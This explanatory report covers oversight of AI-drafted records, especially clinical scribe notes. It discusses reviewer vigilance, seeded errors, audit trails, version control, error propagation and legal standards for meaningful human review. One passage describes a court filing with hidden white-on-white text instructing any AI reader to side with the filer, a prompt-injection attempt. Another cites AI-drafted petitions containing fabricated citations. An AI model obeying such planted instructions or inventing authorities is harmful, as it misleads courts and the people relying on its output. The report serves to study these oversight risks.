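The evidence on loss of skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

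*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that difference almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The study covered only months of exposure to the AI and was too small to rule out a loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

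A doctor who has not written a note for three years may forget what a complete one contains, which would make omissions even harder to notice. This is a guess, but skill in the underlying work does seem to help with checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each write six short programs with an AI coding agent. Two of the six contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

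A sensible precaution is to have reviewers do some of the work themselves, for example by writing the notes for one clinic session a month without the scribe. This also gives the organisation a few human-written notes to compare with the software's.

### When an update brings the errors back

Reviewers can get worse at catching errors without anyone noticing while the software keeps improving. Suppose that at first 5% of records contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Six months later, only 1% of records contain an error, but reviewers catch only 20% of them. Then a software update brings the error rate back to 5%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 records at each stage.

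| | Error rate | Catch rate | Corrected | Still faulty | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Six months later | 1% | 20% | 20 | 80 | 0.8% |
| After the update | 5% | 20% | 100 | 400 | 4.0% |

The organisation has lost most of the benefit of the better software and nearly all of its protection against a worse version, but someone who audits only the stored records sees the residual error rate fall from 1.0% to 0.8% and may conclude that all is well. After the update, corrections rise from 20 to 100, which a manager might mistake for greater care, while the number of faulty records in storage is four times what it was at the start.

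The fall to 20% is invented, but a smaller fall would still do damage. The catch rate of the perfectly reasonable reviewer in the earlier example falls from 84% to 57%, which would raise the residual error rate after the update to 2.2%, nearly three times its original level.

Reviewers may notice the new errors and start checking properly again, but results from Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that one obvious failure may not keep them alert for long. In some of the study's tasks, the agent's program visibly failed its tests. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after such a failure, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task that the agent did correctly came in between, they fixed the fault in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so it is uncertain.

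Vendors can make a bad update less likely. Aslim and colleagues report that before each release, Abridge has clinicians compare notes from the old and new models without knowing which is which. It then gives the new model to a small group of trained users before releasing it more widely. Such tests should catch a general decline in note quality, but they could miss a fault that affects only one hospital's templates or patients.

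### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Breaks help most in tasks like Mackworth's, where the watcher cannot control the pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also review an airport study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks detected as many test threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Their own results suggest that reviewers should be free to decide when to pause. In the mammogram study, experts' recall rate rose again after a break, so a pause can partly reset their threshold for recall, but most of the extra recalls were false alarms. These findings don't suggest that breaks can reverse a decline over months.

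Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of one agent's work, but they did not test this. Newer reviewers in their data approved fewer changes, but that doesn't prove they caught more errors. A newcomer also has to learn the software's usual mistakes. Rotation is practical for insurance claims or registry entries, where any trained reviewer can open the file, but a doctor cannot hand over clinic notes for review by a colleague who was not in the room.

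The evidence on feedback seems contradictory. Feedback helped Mackworth's observers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. But everyone saw the results, so practice could explain the improvement. Caruso and colleagues, however, found that feedback after every item made the prevalence effect worse. They attribute this to people learning to expect nothing, because when targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

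Telling reviewers about the errors they missed may work better than confirming each correct approval. Reviewers could meet briefly each month to go through a few missed errors and see where the source material contradicted the record. Some experimenters have raised detection by telling people they missed more errors than they did. An organisation should not copy that, because staff who discover the deception will have good reason to ignore later feedback.

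### Seeded errors as a remedy

Seeded errors can measure the catch rate and also make errors less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

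In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra screens scattered among these, all with a T and followed by feedback. They found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens than they did without the extras, and false alarms stayed rare. Grouping the extra screens together, with a T on half of them, worked about as well.

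The gain did not carry over well to other targets. When students searched for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter the extra screens showed more often. Seeding records with wrong doses may therefore do little to help reviewers notice missing allergies, so the seeds need to include the omissions that matter most. Another experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback.

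The amount of seeding needed could be considerable. The scattered extras raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. An office that handles 200 records a day, 1% of them faulty, would need eight or nine seeds a day to raise the share to 5%. Reviewing them at 4.5 minutes each would take about 40 minutes a day, and somebody would also have to write them.

If seeded errors make reviewers more alert, a week of heavy seeding will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. Light seeding all year gives a fairer figure, and any alertness it produces also helps reviewers catch real errors.

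### Approval runs and control charts

Yu and colleagues also propose auditing long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. They did not test this either, and the length that should cause concern depends on the error rate. If 5% of records are faulty, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors finds one in 4% of records. This reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 74 records in a row. If 1% of records are faulty, a run of 373 is equally unusual. A rule that flags every run of 100 would be useful at first, but it would flag careful reviewers once the software improved.

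The auditor should recheck a random sample of records from the run against their source before drawing any conclusion. Telling reviewers what run length triggers an audit would be a mistake, because they could avoid one by making a trivial correction now and then.

Control charts can show when a rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Walter Shewhart devised them for telephone manufacturing in the 1920s. The organisation plots a rate at regular intervals and investigates any point outside the limits

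average rate ± 3 × √[average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ *n*],

where *n* is the number of records behind each point. Suppose a second reader who misses nothing checks 100 unedited drafts a week, and 1% of them are usually faulty. The upper limit is about 4%, so four faulty drafts trigger an investigation. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, there is a 74% chance that the chart will show it in the first week.

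The catch rate needs its own chart. With 50 seeded errors a quarter and a usual catch rate of 80%, the chart's lower limit is 63%. A fall to 50% would almost certainly cross that limit, but a fall to 70% would cross it only about one time in seven. For slow declines, adding up the shortfall from quarter to quarter works better, because several slightly low results then count together. The organisation should also keep the original 80% as its reference, because an average recalculated every quarter would fall along with the catch rate.

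A chart of corrections requires nothing extra and can still be useful. In the update example, corrections would jump from two per 1,000 records to ten, well outside the limits. But the earlier fall from 40 to two would look like a success.

### Checking again after each software change

After an update, an organisation that had moved to sampling can go back to reading every record for a while. This would not have helped in the example above, because reviewers were already reading every record when the residual error rate jumped to 4%. They needed to check more carefully, and Mackworth's results give little reason to think that a memo asking for extra attention would make them do so.

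Changing who checks the records, and how, is safer. Second readers with access to the source material could check the new version's first 300 records, which would take about 22 hours at 4.5 minutes each. If they find every error, they should expect about three faulty records at an error rate of 1% and 15 at 5%. Treating eight or more faulty records as a sign that the error rate has returned to 5% would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time at either rate. Ordinary reviewers could have smaller workloads until the result is known, and could be shown a few of the errors that the second readers have found.

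None of this can start on time unless the vendor announces its updates, so the contract should require notice. Where the software allows it, the organisation can also give the new version to a few staff first. A bad update then affects fewer records, and the second readers can compare the new version with the old one on the same week's work.

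## Keeping, re-checking and correcting records over long periods

Clinics usually keep a note many years longer than the recording it came from. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, while the signed notes stay in the patient's chart. England's NHS keeps a GP record until ten years after the patient dies. Even if a note stays in use for only ten years, a 30-day limit on recordings means a reviewer can compare the two for less than 1% of that time.

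A doctor who suspects an error after the recording is gone has to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results, pharmacy records and people's memories. Pharmacy records may show that a patient never took 10 mg of her blood pressure drug, but if the note left out that she mentioned breathlessness on her way out, nothing else in the chart will reveal it.

Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts of a hearing carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither written nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts alone, however carefully, would probably have exposed few of them.

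### What to keep

| Item | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|
| Source material, exactly as the software received it | To check whether the record is accurate |
| First draft | To tell the software's errors from those a person added |
| Signed version | To know what the reviewer approved |
| Software version, template and any earlier records used as input | To find other records with the same fault |
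| Reviewer's name and time of approval | To find other records approved by someone who was missing errors |
| Later changes, with author, time and reason | To reconstruct what a reader saw on a given day |
| Recipients of each copy | To send them corrections |

The source has to stay in its original form because people and software can get different information from the same file. In another case Hopkins describes, a man hid white text on a white background in his court filings, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The court was not using AI to decide the matter, so the trick failed. But if a court had used AI and kept only a printout, nobody could have worked out later what had influenced the software.

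Storing recordings is cheap. Physicians in the study by Aslim and colleagues logged an average of 506 minutes of audio and 29 notes a month, or about 17 minutes per note. At 32 kilobits a second, enough for clear speech, the recordings behind 40,000 notes would take up about 170 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold. It costs more to protect the recordings and to search them when a patient or a court asks for a copy.

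Privacy is a better reason to keep less. A recording contains much that doesn't belong in the note, such as a patient's remarks about a daughter's divorce, and a data breach would expose all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Old drafts are less risky, but somebody could mistake one for the final record, or another program could take data from it. Old drafts therefore belong in separate storage that other software cannot read.

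Hospitals have options between deleting all recordings after 30 days and keeping them all for decades. A hospital could keep every recording for 90 days, so that patients have time to read their notes and object, and then delete all but a random 2%, which it would keep for two years with the patients' consent. The hospital could use this sample to estimate the error rate of an old software version, but not to correct notes whose recordings had been deleted. The estimate would be somewhat off if patients with sensitive problems refused consent more often.

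Reviewers should also leave a brief explanation when they knowingly depart from the source. Physicians who use Abridge, the scribe in that study, can edit the note but not the transcript. If a doctor misstates a dose as "fifty" and then corrects the note to 15, a later checker who compares the two will think the correct dose is an error. A few words are enough to prevent this. They should be required only where the note contradicts the transcript, because requiring a reason for every edit would discourage corrections.

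### Rules on drafts, logs and audit trails

Section 13663 of the California Penal Code covers police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. The agency must keep the first draft, which the AI produced alone, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and what footage, if any, the report is based on. The officer signs the final version to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The draft does not count as the officer's statement.

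EFF, a digital rights group, backed the bill because a finished report does not show which parts the AI wrote. An officer could therefore blame the software for a false sentence, and nobody could prove otherwise. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association raised a wider concern in a California State Senate press release, saying that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

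A defence lawyer who has both the draft and the final report can see every sentence that the officer added, removed or left alone, but can't tell whether the officer read the unchanged ones. Section 13663 also requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but doesn't set a period for keeping that footage. If an agency deletes the video first, the draft and the report will remain with nothing to check them against.

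Other American authorities have responded differently, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The AI Blind Spot* (2026). Utah requires disclosure and certification by the report's author. The Illinois State Police prohibits using text-based AI to draft reports. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, rejected AI-assisted narratives in 2024. Their reasons included accuracy, retention and the risk of failing in their duty to give the defence evidence that favours it.

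The European Union's AI Act sets much shorter periods for individual outputs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and organisations that use them, must keep the systems' automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Someone who challenges a decision after a year might therefore find that the logs for their case are gone, even though the system's documentation is still available.

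Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes some decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits, but many record-drafting tools may fall outside it.

US drug manufacturers have worked under a stricter rule since 1997. *Controls for closed systems*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires their computer systems to record the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record. It must also keep a dated history of changes to the system's documentation, which could help an investigator identify which software version was in use on a given day.

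The rule has been applied less strictly than it is written. In guidance, the US drug regulator, FDA, said it did not intend to enforce some parts, including those on audit trails and record retention, while it re-examined them. Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented requirements in the industry. Many teams log who changed what and when, and assume this is enough.

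European medicines regulators are moving to tighten controls. *Joint Stakeholders Consultation on the Revision of Chapter 4*, from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, proposes stronger rules on audit trails and a new annex on AI in drug manufacturing. GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* gives a target date of the end of 2026 for the revised rules on computer systems.

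| | AI-drafted police reports in California | High-risk AI systems in the EU | US drug manufacturing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to keep | First draft, user's identity, footage used | Automatic logs, technical documentation | Time-stamped history of every change |
| Minimum period | As long as the official report | Six months for logs, ten years for documentation | As long as the record |
| Original source material | Trail identifies it, no period set | Not covered by the log rule | Depends on other drug rules |

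It makes sense to tie the retention period for drafts and change histories to the life of the record, as California and the drug rule do. These files are small and usually add little personal information to what the record already contains. Recordings are more intrusive, so keeping them as long would be hard to justify.

### A corrected draft that never reached the court

Storing every version does not help much if the wrong one goes out. The Florida filing mentioned in the first section is an example. A lawyer petitioned Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a lower court's order. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the court described the petition as "riddled with false citations and arguments". The petition cited a nonexistent decision that it attributed to the same court. The judges dismissed the petition on June 30 and ordered the lawyer to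 explain himself.

He replied that he normally has AI software research and draft a document, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and removed the false citations, but had opened the wrong version while making his final edits and filed the AI's initial draft. He sent the court the petition he said he had meant to file.

On August 12 the judges referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. They held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in it. The National Law Review describes a Florida rule, effective June 15, under which everyone who signs a court filing vouches that its legal authorities exist and are accurately cited.

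The version the lawyer had meant to file was also defective. It did not mention the law, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no power to hear such a petition. He said he had checked every citation in the draft, but checking citations cannot reveal an authority that the draft leaves out. With better version control, he would have filed the intended version, but that petition would have failed too.

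Version control could also have settled whether his story was true. The judges had only his word for when he made the corrections, and they call his account an allegation throughout. A time-stamped history that he could not alter would have shown whether the corrected petition existed before he filed the other one.

Hopkins wants approval tied to a specific version. Software can do this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. The system stores the hash when the reviewer approves a document. When someone tries to file or send a document, the system recalculates the hash and blocks the submission if the two differ. An office without such a system can have its software print "unreviewed draft" across every page until somebody approves the text. The Florida lawyer promised to confirm in future that he is submitting the right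 draft, but this relies on his attention, which had just lapsed.

Clinics face a similar problem after a doctor signs a note. If a medical coder receives the note at five o'clock and the doctor corrects a diagnosis at six, the coder is working from an outdated version. The system should update the chart and also send the coder the correction.

### How one error becomes several

In the earlier example of the knee visit, the doctor using the poor screen signed a note listing a penicillin allergy that the software had guessed from an unclear word. A second doctor might copy the allergy into the next note along with the rest of the patient's history. It might then pass in a referral letter to a specialist at another hospital, where nobody can correct the original note. False diagnoses can also spread through billing. If a coder puts a mistaken diagnosis of diabetes on a claim, it enters the insurer's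 files.

An AI scribe such as Abridge could also bring the allergy back at the next visit, even if nobody mentions it, because its drafts draw on earlier notes as well as the conversation. A second model checks each draft against the conversation, which should help when the conversation contradicts the chart. If the allergy doesn't come up, the outcome depends on how the software treats information from earlier notes.

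After a year, four documents may list the allergy. A reader will naturally take them as confirming one another, although all four come from one unclear word.

Suppose that each new note has an 80% chance of repeating an error from the note before it, and that once the error drops out it does not return. Over the next ten visits, the error will appear in an average of

0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 3.6

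further notes. Correcting the first note does nothing about these. Nor does it prevent the software from making the same mistake again, because Abridge's models do not learn automatically from physicians' edits.

### What studies of copied text found

Doctors were spreading errors this way long before they had AI scribes. For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed all 104 million notes about adult patients that the University of Pennsylvania's health system produced from 2015 to 2020. They counted text as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Almost half the duplicated text came from notes by a different author, though shared templates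 may account for some of this.

Steinkamp and colleagues did not check whether the copied text was accurate. They warn that an error can spread through a chart until it becomes impossible to correct, because there are too many copies and no way to mark information as wrong. They attribute the copying to clinicians having to start a new document for each visit, rather than to laziness. Copying is then the main way to keep old but important facts where the next reader will see them. A ban on copying would scatter those facts across hundreds of notes.

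Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied an intensive care unit at a US academic hospital, where copied text grew from 42% of junior doctors' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against orders, scans, drug charts and specialists' recommendations, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. In one note, "No new imaging" remained from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays.

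Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, 143 were statements that contradicted the evidence, and 58 were outdated statements. How many of these errors were caused by copying is less clear. Only the outdated statements were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text. The reviewer could not see the typed and templated text, so some of the supposed omissions may have appeared there. Since nobody checked the typed text for errors, the study cannot show that copied text is worse than typed text.

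In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinician respondents admitted forgetting to update copied passages, especially when busy.

AI drafting could make errors harder to trace. A search for runs of ten identical words finds text a doctor has pasted, but it will miss many facts a language model has taken from an old note and reworded. This is a strong reason for the software to record which earlier notes it used for each statement.

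Sorin and Klang propose that researchers follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. At each point, researchers would check whether the information was correct and complete when it was reused, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it affected care. Their article is a short commentary with no original data. Such a study would have to look backwards, because a researcher who finds a wrong dose in a current chart cannot ethically wait to see where it goes. A hospital could start with 50 confirmed errors in old notes and trace each one through the following six months.

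### When to check an old record again

Organisations cannot keep rereading everything they store, so they should decide beforehand what will prompt a second check. One good time to check a record is just before somebody uses it for a serious decision. A wrong allergy entry may do no harm for years until a surgeon relies on it, and a police report matters much more once a prosecutor decides to bring charges. The checker can concentrate on the few facts that the decision depends on.

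Drug manufacturers have a version of this rule. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives guidance on keeping manufacturing data reliable. According to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018), when a regulation requires a company to review data at a particular point, such as before releasing a batch, the company should review the audit trail then too. An insurer could likewise check a file's history before denying an expensive treatment, to see whether anyone had changed the key facts and why.

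Checking a record before using it works only if the source material still exists. Police footage should therefore be kept until the trial and any appeals are over.

Finding a fault is another reason to re-check old records. The fault may be in the software, such as a template that inserts examinations nobody carried out, or in the review, such as when a reviewer missed most errors. US laboratories do something similar when they re-examine a patient's old slides after a cancer diagnosis.

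The third prompt is an objection from the person the record describes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, sent a survey to 136,815 US patients who could read their doctors' notes online, and 29,656 responded. About one in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these considered it serious. The very serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, wrong medication and notes about a different patient.

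Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) identified errors, and in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 (17.8%) had noticed some. All these figures measure how many of the surveyed patients reported errors, not how many records contain them. Patients who have found a mistake may be more likely to answer a survey, some of the reports are disagreements with the doctor, and patients will have missed many errors.

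Patients nonetheless know things that no auditor can find in the chart. In *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, one respondent read in their record that they had been suicidal for years, "which is not true at all". Another had rectal bleeding that the notes recorded as absent. Patients seem worse at finding omissions. In the survey of 445, most of those who described an error reported incorrect information, and fewer reported something missing, whereas the intensive care reviewer found mostly omissions. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but patients' objections are unlikely to catch many of the omissions that reviewers miss.

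When a patient objects to a note, the organisation should immediately stop any scheduled deletion of the source material. It should also check a few other notes from the same software version and template, since the patient may have found the first sign of a wider fault. If recordings are deleted after 30 days, a patient who first reads the note six weeks after the visit will object too late for the recording to be saved.

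### A look-back review of 40,000 notes

A *look-back review* means re-checking old records after someone finds a fault in the system or the reviewer that produced them. Suppose a hospital learns in September that the version of its scribe software it used from January to August sometimes misstated what the doctor and patient had said. That version produced 40,000 notes, about 5,000 a month, and doctors signed them all.

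The hospital first has to stop deleting recordings and list the affected notes. It can list them only if each note includes its software version. Second readers then compare a random sample of 500 notes with their sources, which takes about 38 hours at 4.5 minutes each. They find 12 faulty notes, or 2.4%. That suggests about 960 of the 40,000 notes are faulty, but given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,700.

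Checking every note would take

40,000 × 4.5 minutes = 3,000 hours,

or about a month's work for 20 people who do nothing else. This assumes that they compare the note with a transcript. Listening to every recording in full, at 17 minutes each, would take more than 11,000 hours.

To save time, the hospital can look for something that the faulty notes have in common. Suppose 10 of the 12 record a medication change, and only 6,000 of the 40,000 notes do. Reading those 6,000 would take 450 hours and find about 800 of the 960 faulty notes. But 12 notes is a small sample, and the true share of faulty notes that record a medication change could be as low as about half. The targeted check would then miss about 480 of them.

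A random sample of the other 34,000 notes would test the pattern. Reading 1,000 of them takes another 75 hours. If five are faulty, the 34,000 probably include between about 55 and 400 faulty notes.

The hospital could also put a warning on all 40,000 notes and have staff check each one only when somebody next needs it for a decision. If people need 6,000 of the notes in the first year, and these are as likely to be faulty as the rest, staff will find about 144 faulty notes. The table compares the approaches, assuming the checkers miss nothing.

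| Approach | Notes checked | Hours | Faulty notes found | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 40,000 | 3,000 | 960 | 0 |
| Targeted at medication changes | 6,000 | 450 | 800 | 160 |
| At the point of use, first year | 6,000 | 450 | 144 | 816 |

Point-of-use checking finds errors no faster than a full check, at about one every three hours, but it finds them in the notes that people are about to rely on. It does not address decisions that doctors have already made. It also fails when another program takes data from a note, because no person sees the warning, so the hospital would have to block registries and AI drafting tools from using the affected notes until somebody has checked them. About 98% of the notes are sound, so staff will soon ignore a general caution. A specific warning, such as "This version sometimes misstated doses", at least directs them to the line they should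 check.

In this case the hospital would do best to check the medication changes first, starting with patients who take the most dangerous drugs, and put warnings on the rest. Reading the remaining 34,000 notes would take 2,550 hours and find about 160 faulty ones, or one every 16 hours. At the earlier figure of $3 a note, that is about $640 per faulty note. The hospital should pay that if the errors are likely to be wrong doses, but not if they are likely to be misspelt street names.

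Checkers miss some errors, which affects both the estimate and the repair. If they catch 60%, the 12 faulty notes found in the sample imply about 20, and the estimated total rises to 1,600. A full check at the same rate would correct 960 and leave 640. The people who carry out a look-back should therefore know exactly what fault to look for, which the doctors who first signed the notes did not know.

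The review is much harder if the hospital has kept to its 30-day limit on storing recordings. In September it would have recordings only for August's notes, about 5,000 of the 40,000. Checking a sample of these would reveal little about January's notes if doctors had since changed how they use the scribe. For the other 35,000 notes, checkers would have to look for conflicts with prescriptions and test results, or phone patients. If the hospital had kept a random 2% of recordings, it would have about 800 spread over the eight months. Those would be enough to estimate the error rate and see which notes to target, but not to correct notes outside the sample.

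Once the duties in the EU's AI Act apply, a provider that finds its high-risk system in breach must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that use it. Those organisations must suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The articles that set out these duties do not require anyone to re-check the records the system has already produced.

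### Making a correction reach the copies

A correction should leave the original entry readable and clearly marked as wrong, with the new text, the date, the author and the reason beside it. The rule for drug manufacturers similarly forbids changes that obscure earlier entries. If the hospital overwrote 10 mg with 5 mg, a doctor who had prescribed from the old note could not show what it contained at the time. But a program that ignores the marking can still use the wrong entry, so the system should pass only the current text to other software.

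To correct the penicillin entry, staff would first change the central allergy list, because prescribing software and new AI drafts may take their data from it. They would then search later notes for the allergy, including reworded versions, and attach a correction to each. They should also send the specialist who received the referral letter a notice that names the error, since a new copy of the whole note would leave the specialist to spot the difference. Someone should confirm that the specialist has updated the other hospital's chart. If a doctor has already avoided penicillin because of the entry, staff should tell both that doctor and the patient about the error.

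Correcting one error this way takes a lot of work, and a look-back review might find 800. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest a more lasting remedy: clinicians would share one document and update it in place, with a history of every version. The allergy would then be recorded in only one place, and everyone who read that chart would see the correction. They would also see any error, so changes would need careful checking. Other organisations with copies would still need separate notices.

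Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, patients can ask a hospital or clinic to amend their records. The provider must act within 60 days, or 90 if it explains the delay in writing. If it agrees to the change, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient.

The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. It can usually also refuse if another organisation created the record, so a patient who finds the false allergy in the specialist's copy may have to go back to the clinic where the error began. After a refusal, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must include, in full or in summary, whenever it discloses the disputed information.

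The GDPR applies to most kinds of personal records, not just medical ones. People can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, normally within a month. The organisation must tell everyone who received the data from it about the change, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The right to completion is particularly useful for machine-generated records, which often omit information.

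These rights protect people less when the source material no longer exists. Suppose a patient says she mentioned her breathlessness, which contradicts the note her doctor signed, and the doctor may not remember. If the organisation chose to delete the recording, it should not treat the signed note as proof that she is wrong. It can add her account to the note, dated and in her own words, and send the amended note to everyone who received the original.

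## Judging whether a review can be relied on

An auditor, regulator or court that has to judge a review usually starts with a policy document and a list of signatures. Neither shows whether anybody compared the records with their sources. The legal tests differ in how much more an outsider must examine.

### What the law demands

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. A decision can therefore still count as solely automated if a person only clicks "approve", even though the article, read literally, doesn't apply once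 any person takes part.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

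The outcome depended on how the banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". How often people follow the software is therefore legal evidence, but it needs careful interpretation, because a reviewer who agrees with accurate software 99% of the time may be checking properly. Most clinic notes fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions. A machine-written assessment that nearly always settles how much care a person receives might count as a decision, but the judgment does not deal with such a case.

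Regulators can act most easily when no human review took place. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The case does not settle how much review would have been enough.

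The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

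The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed criteria in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Decisions that nobody read count as solely automated, even if the sampling plan is statistically sound. The draft also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described the final guidance as forthcoming.

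The change gives British organisations that cannot review every decision properly a reason to be honest about it. They can often admit that the decisions are automated and offer the safeguards, instead of paying someone to approve them without a proper review. The standard is much lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process includes an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence them.

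Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a different test for high-risk systems, which people must be able to oversee "effectively". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must deliver a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 applies to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as the Act's logging duties. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

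Passing one of the European tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 as requiring a person to be involved in each decision and Article 14 as requiring someone who can supervise and intervene. A clerk who approves every file may satisfy a literal reading of Article 22 but fail Article 14.

It is hard to prove or disprove that a reviewer was aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that providers will treat their duty to promote this awareness as met by a warning in the manual. The provider controls the screen, but the employer controls workload and training, which also affect the bias. A single bad approval is rarely enough to prove that bias caused it, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including its time stamps.

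They add that overseers often have no agreed right answer to compare a decision with, for example when judging whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair. This is less of a problem for many records. If the recording still exists, a reviewer can check whether the doctor said 5 mg or 10 mg.

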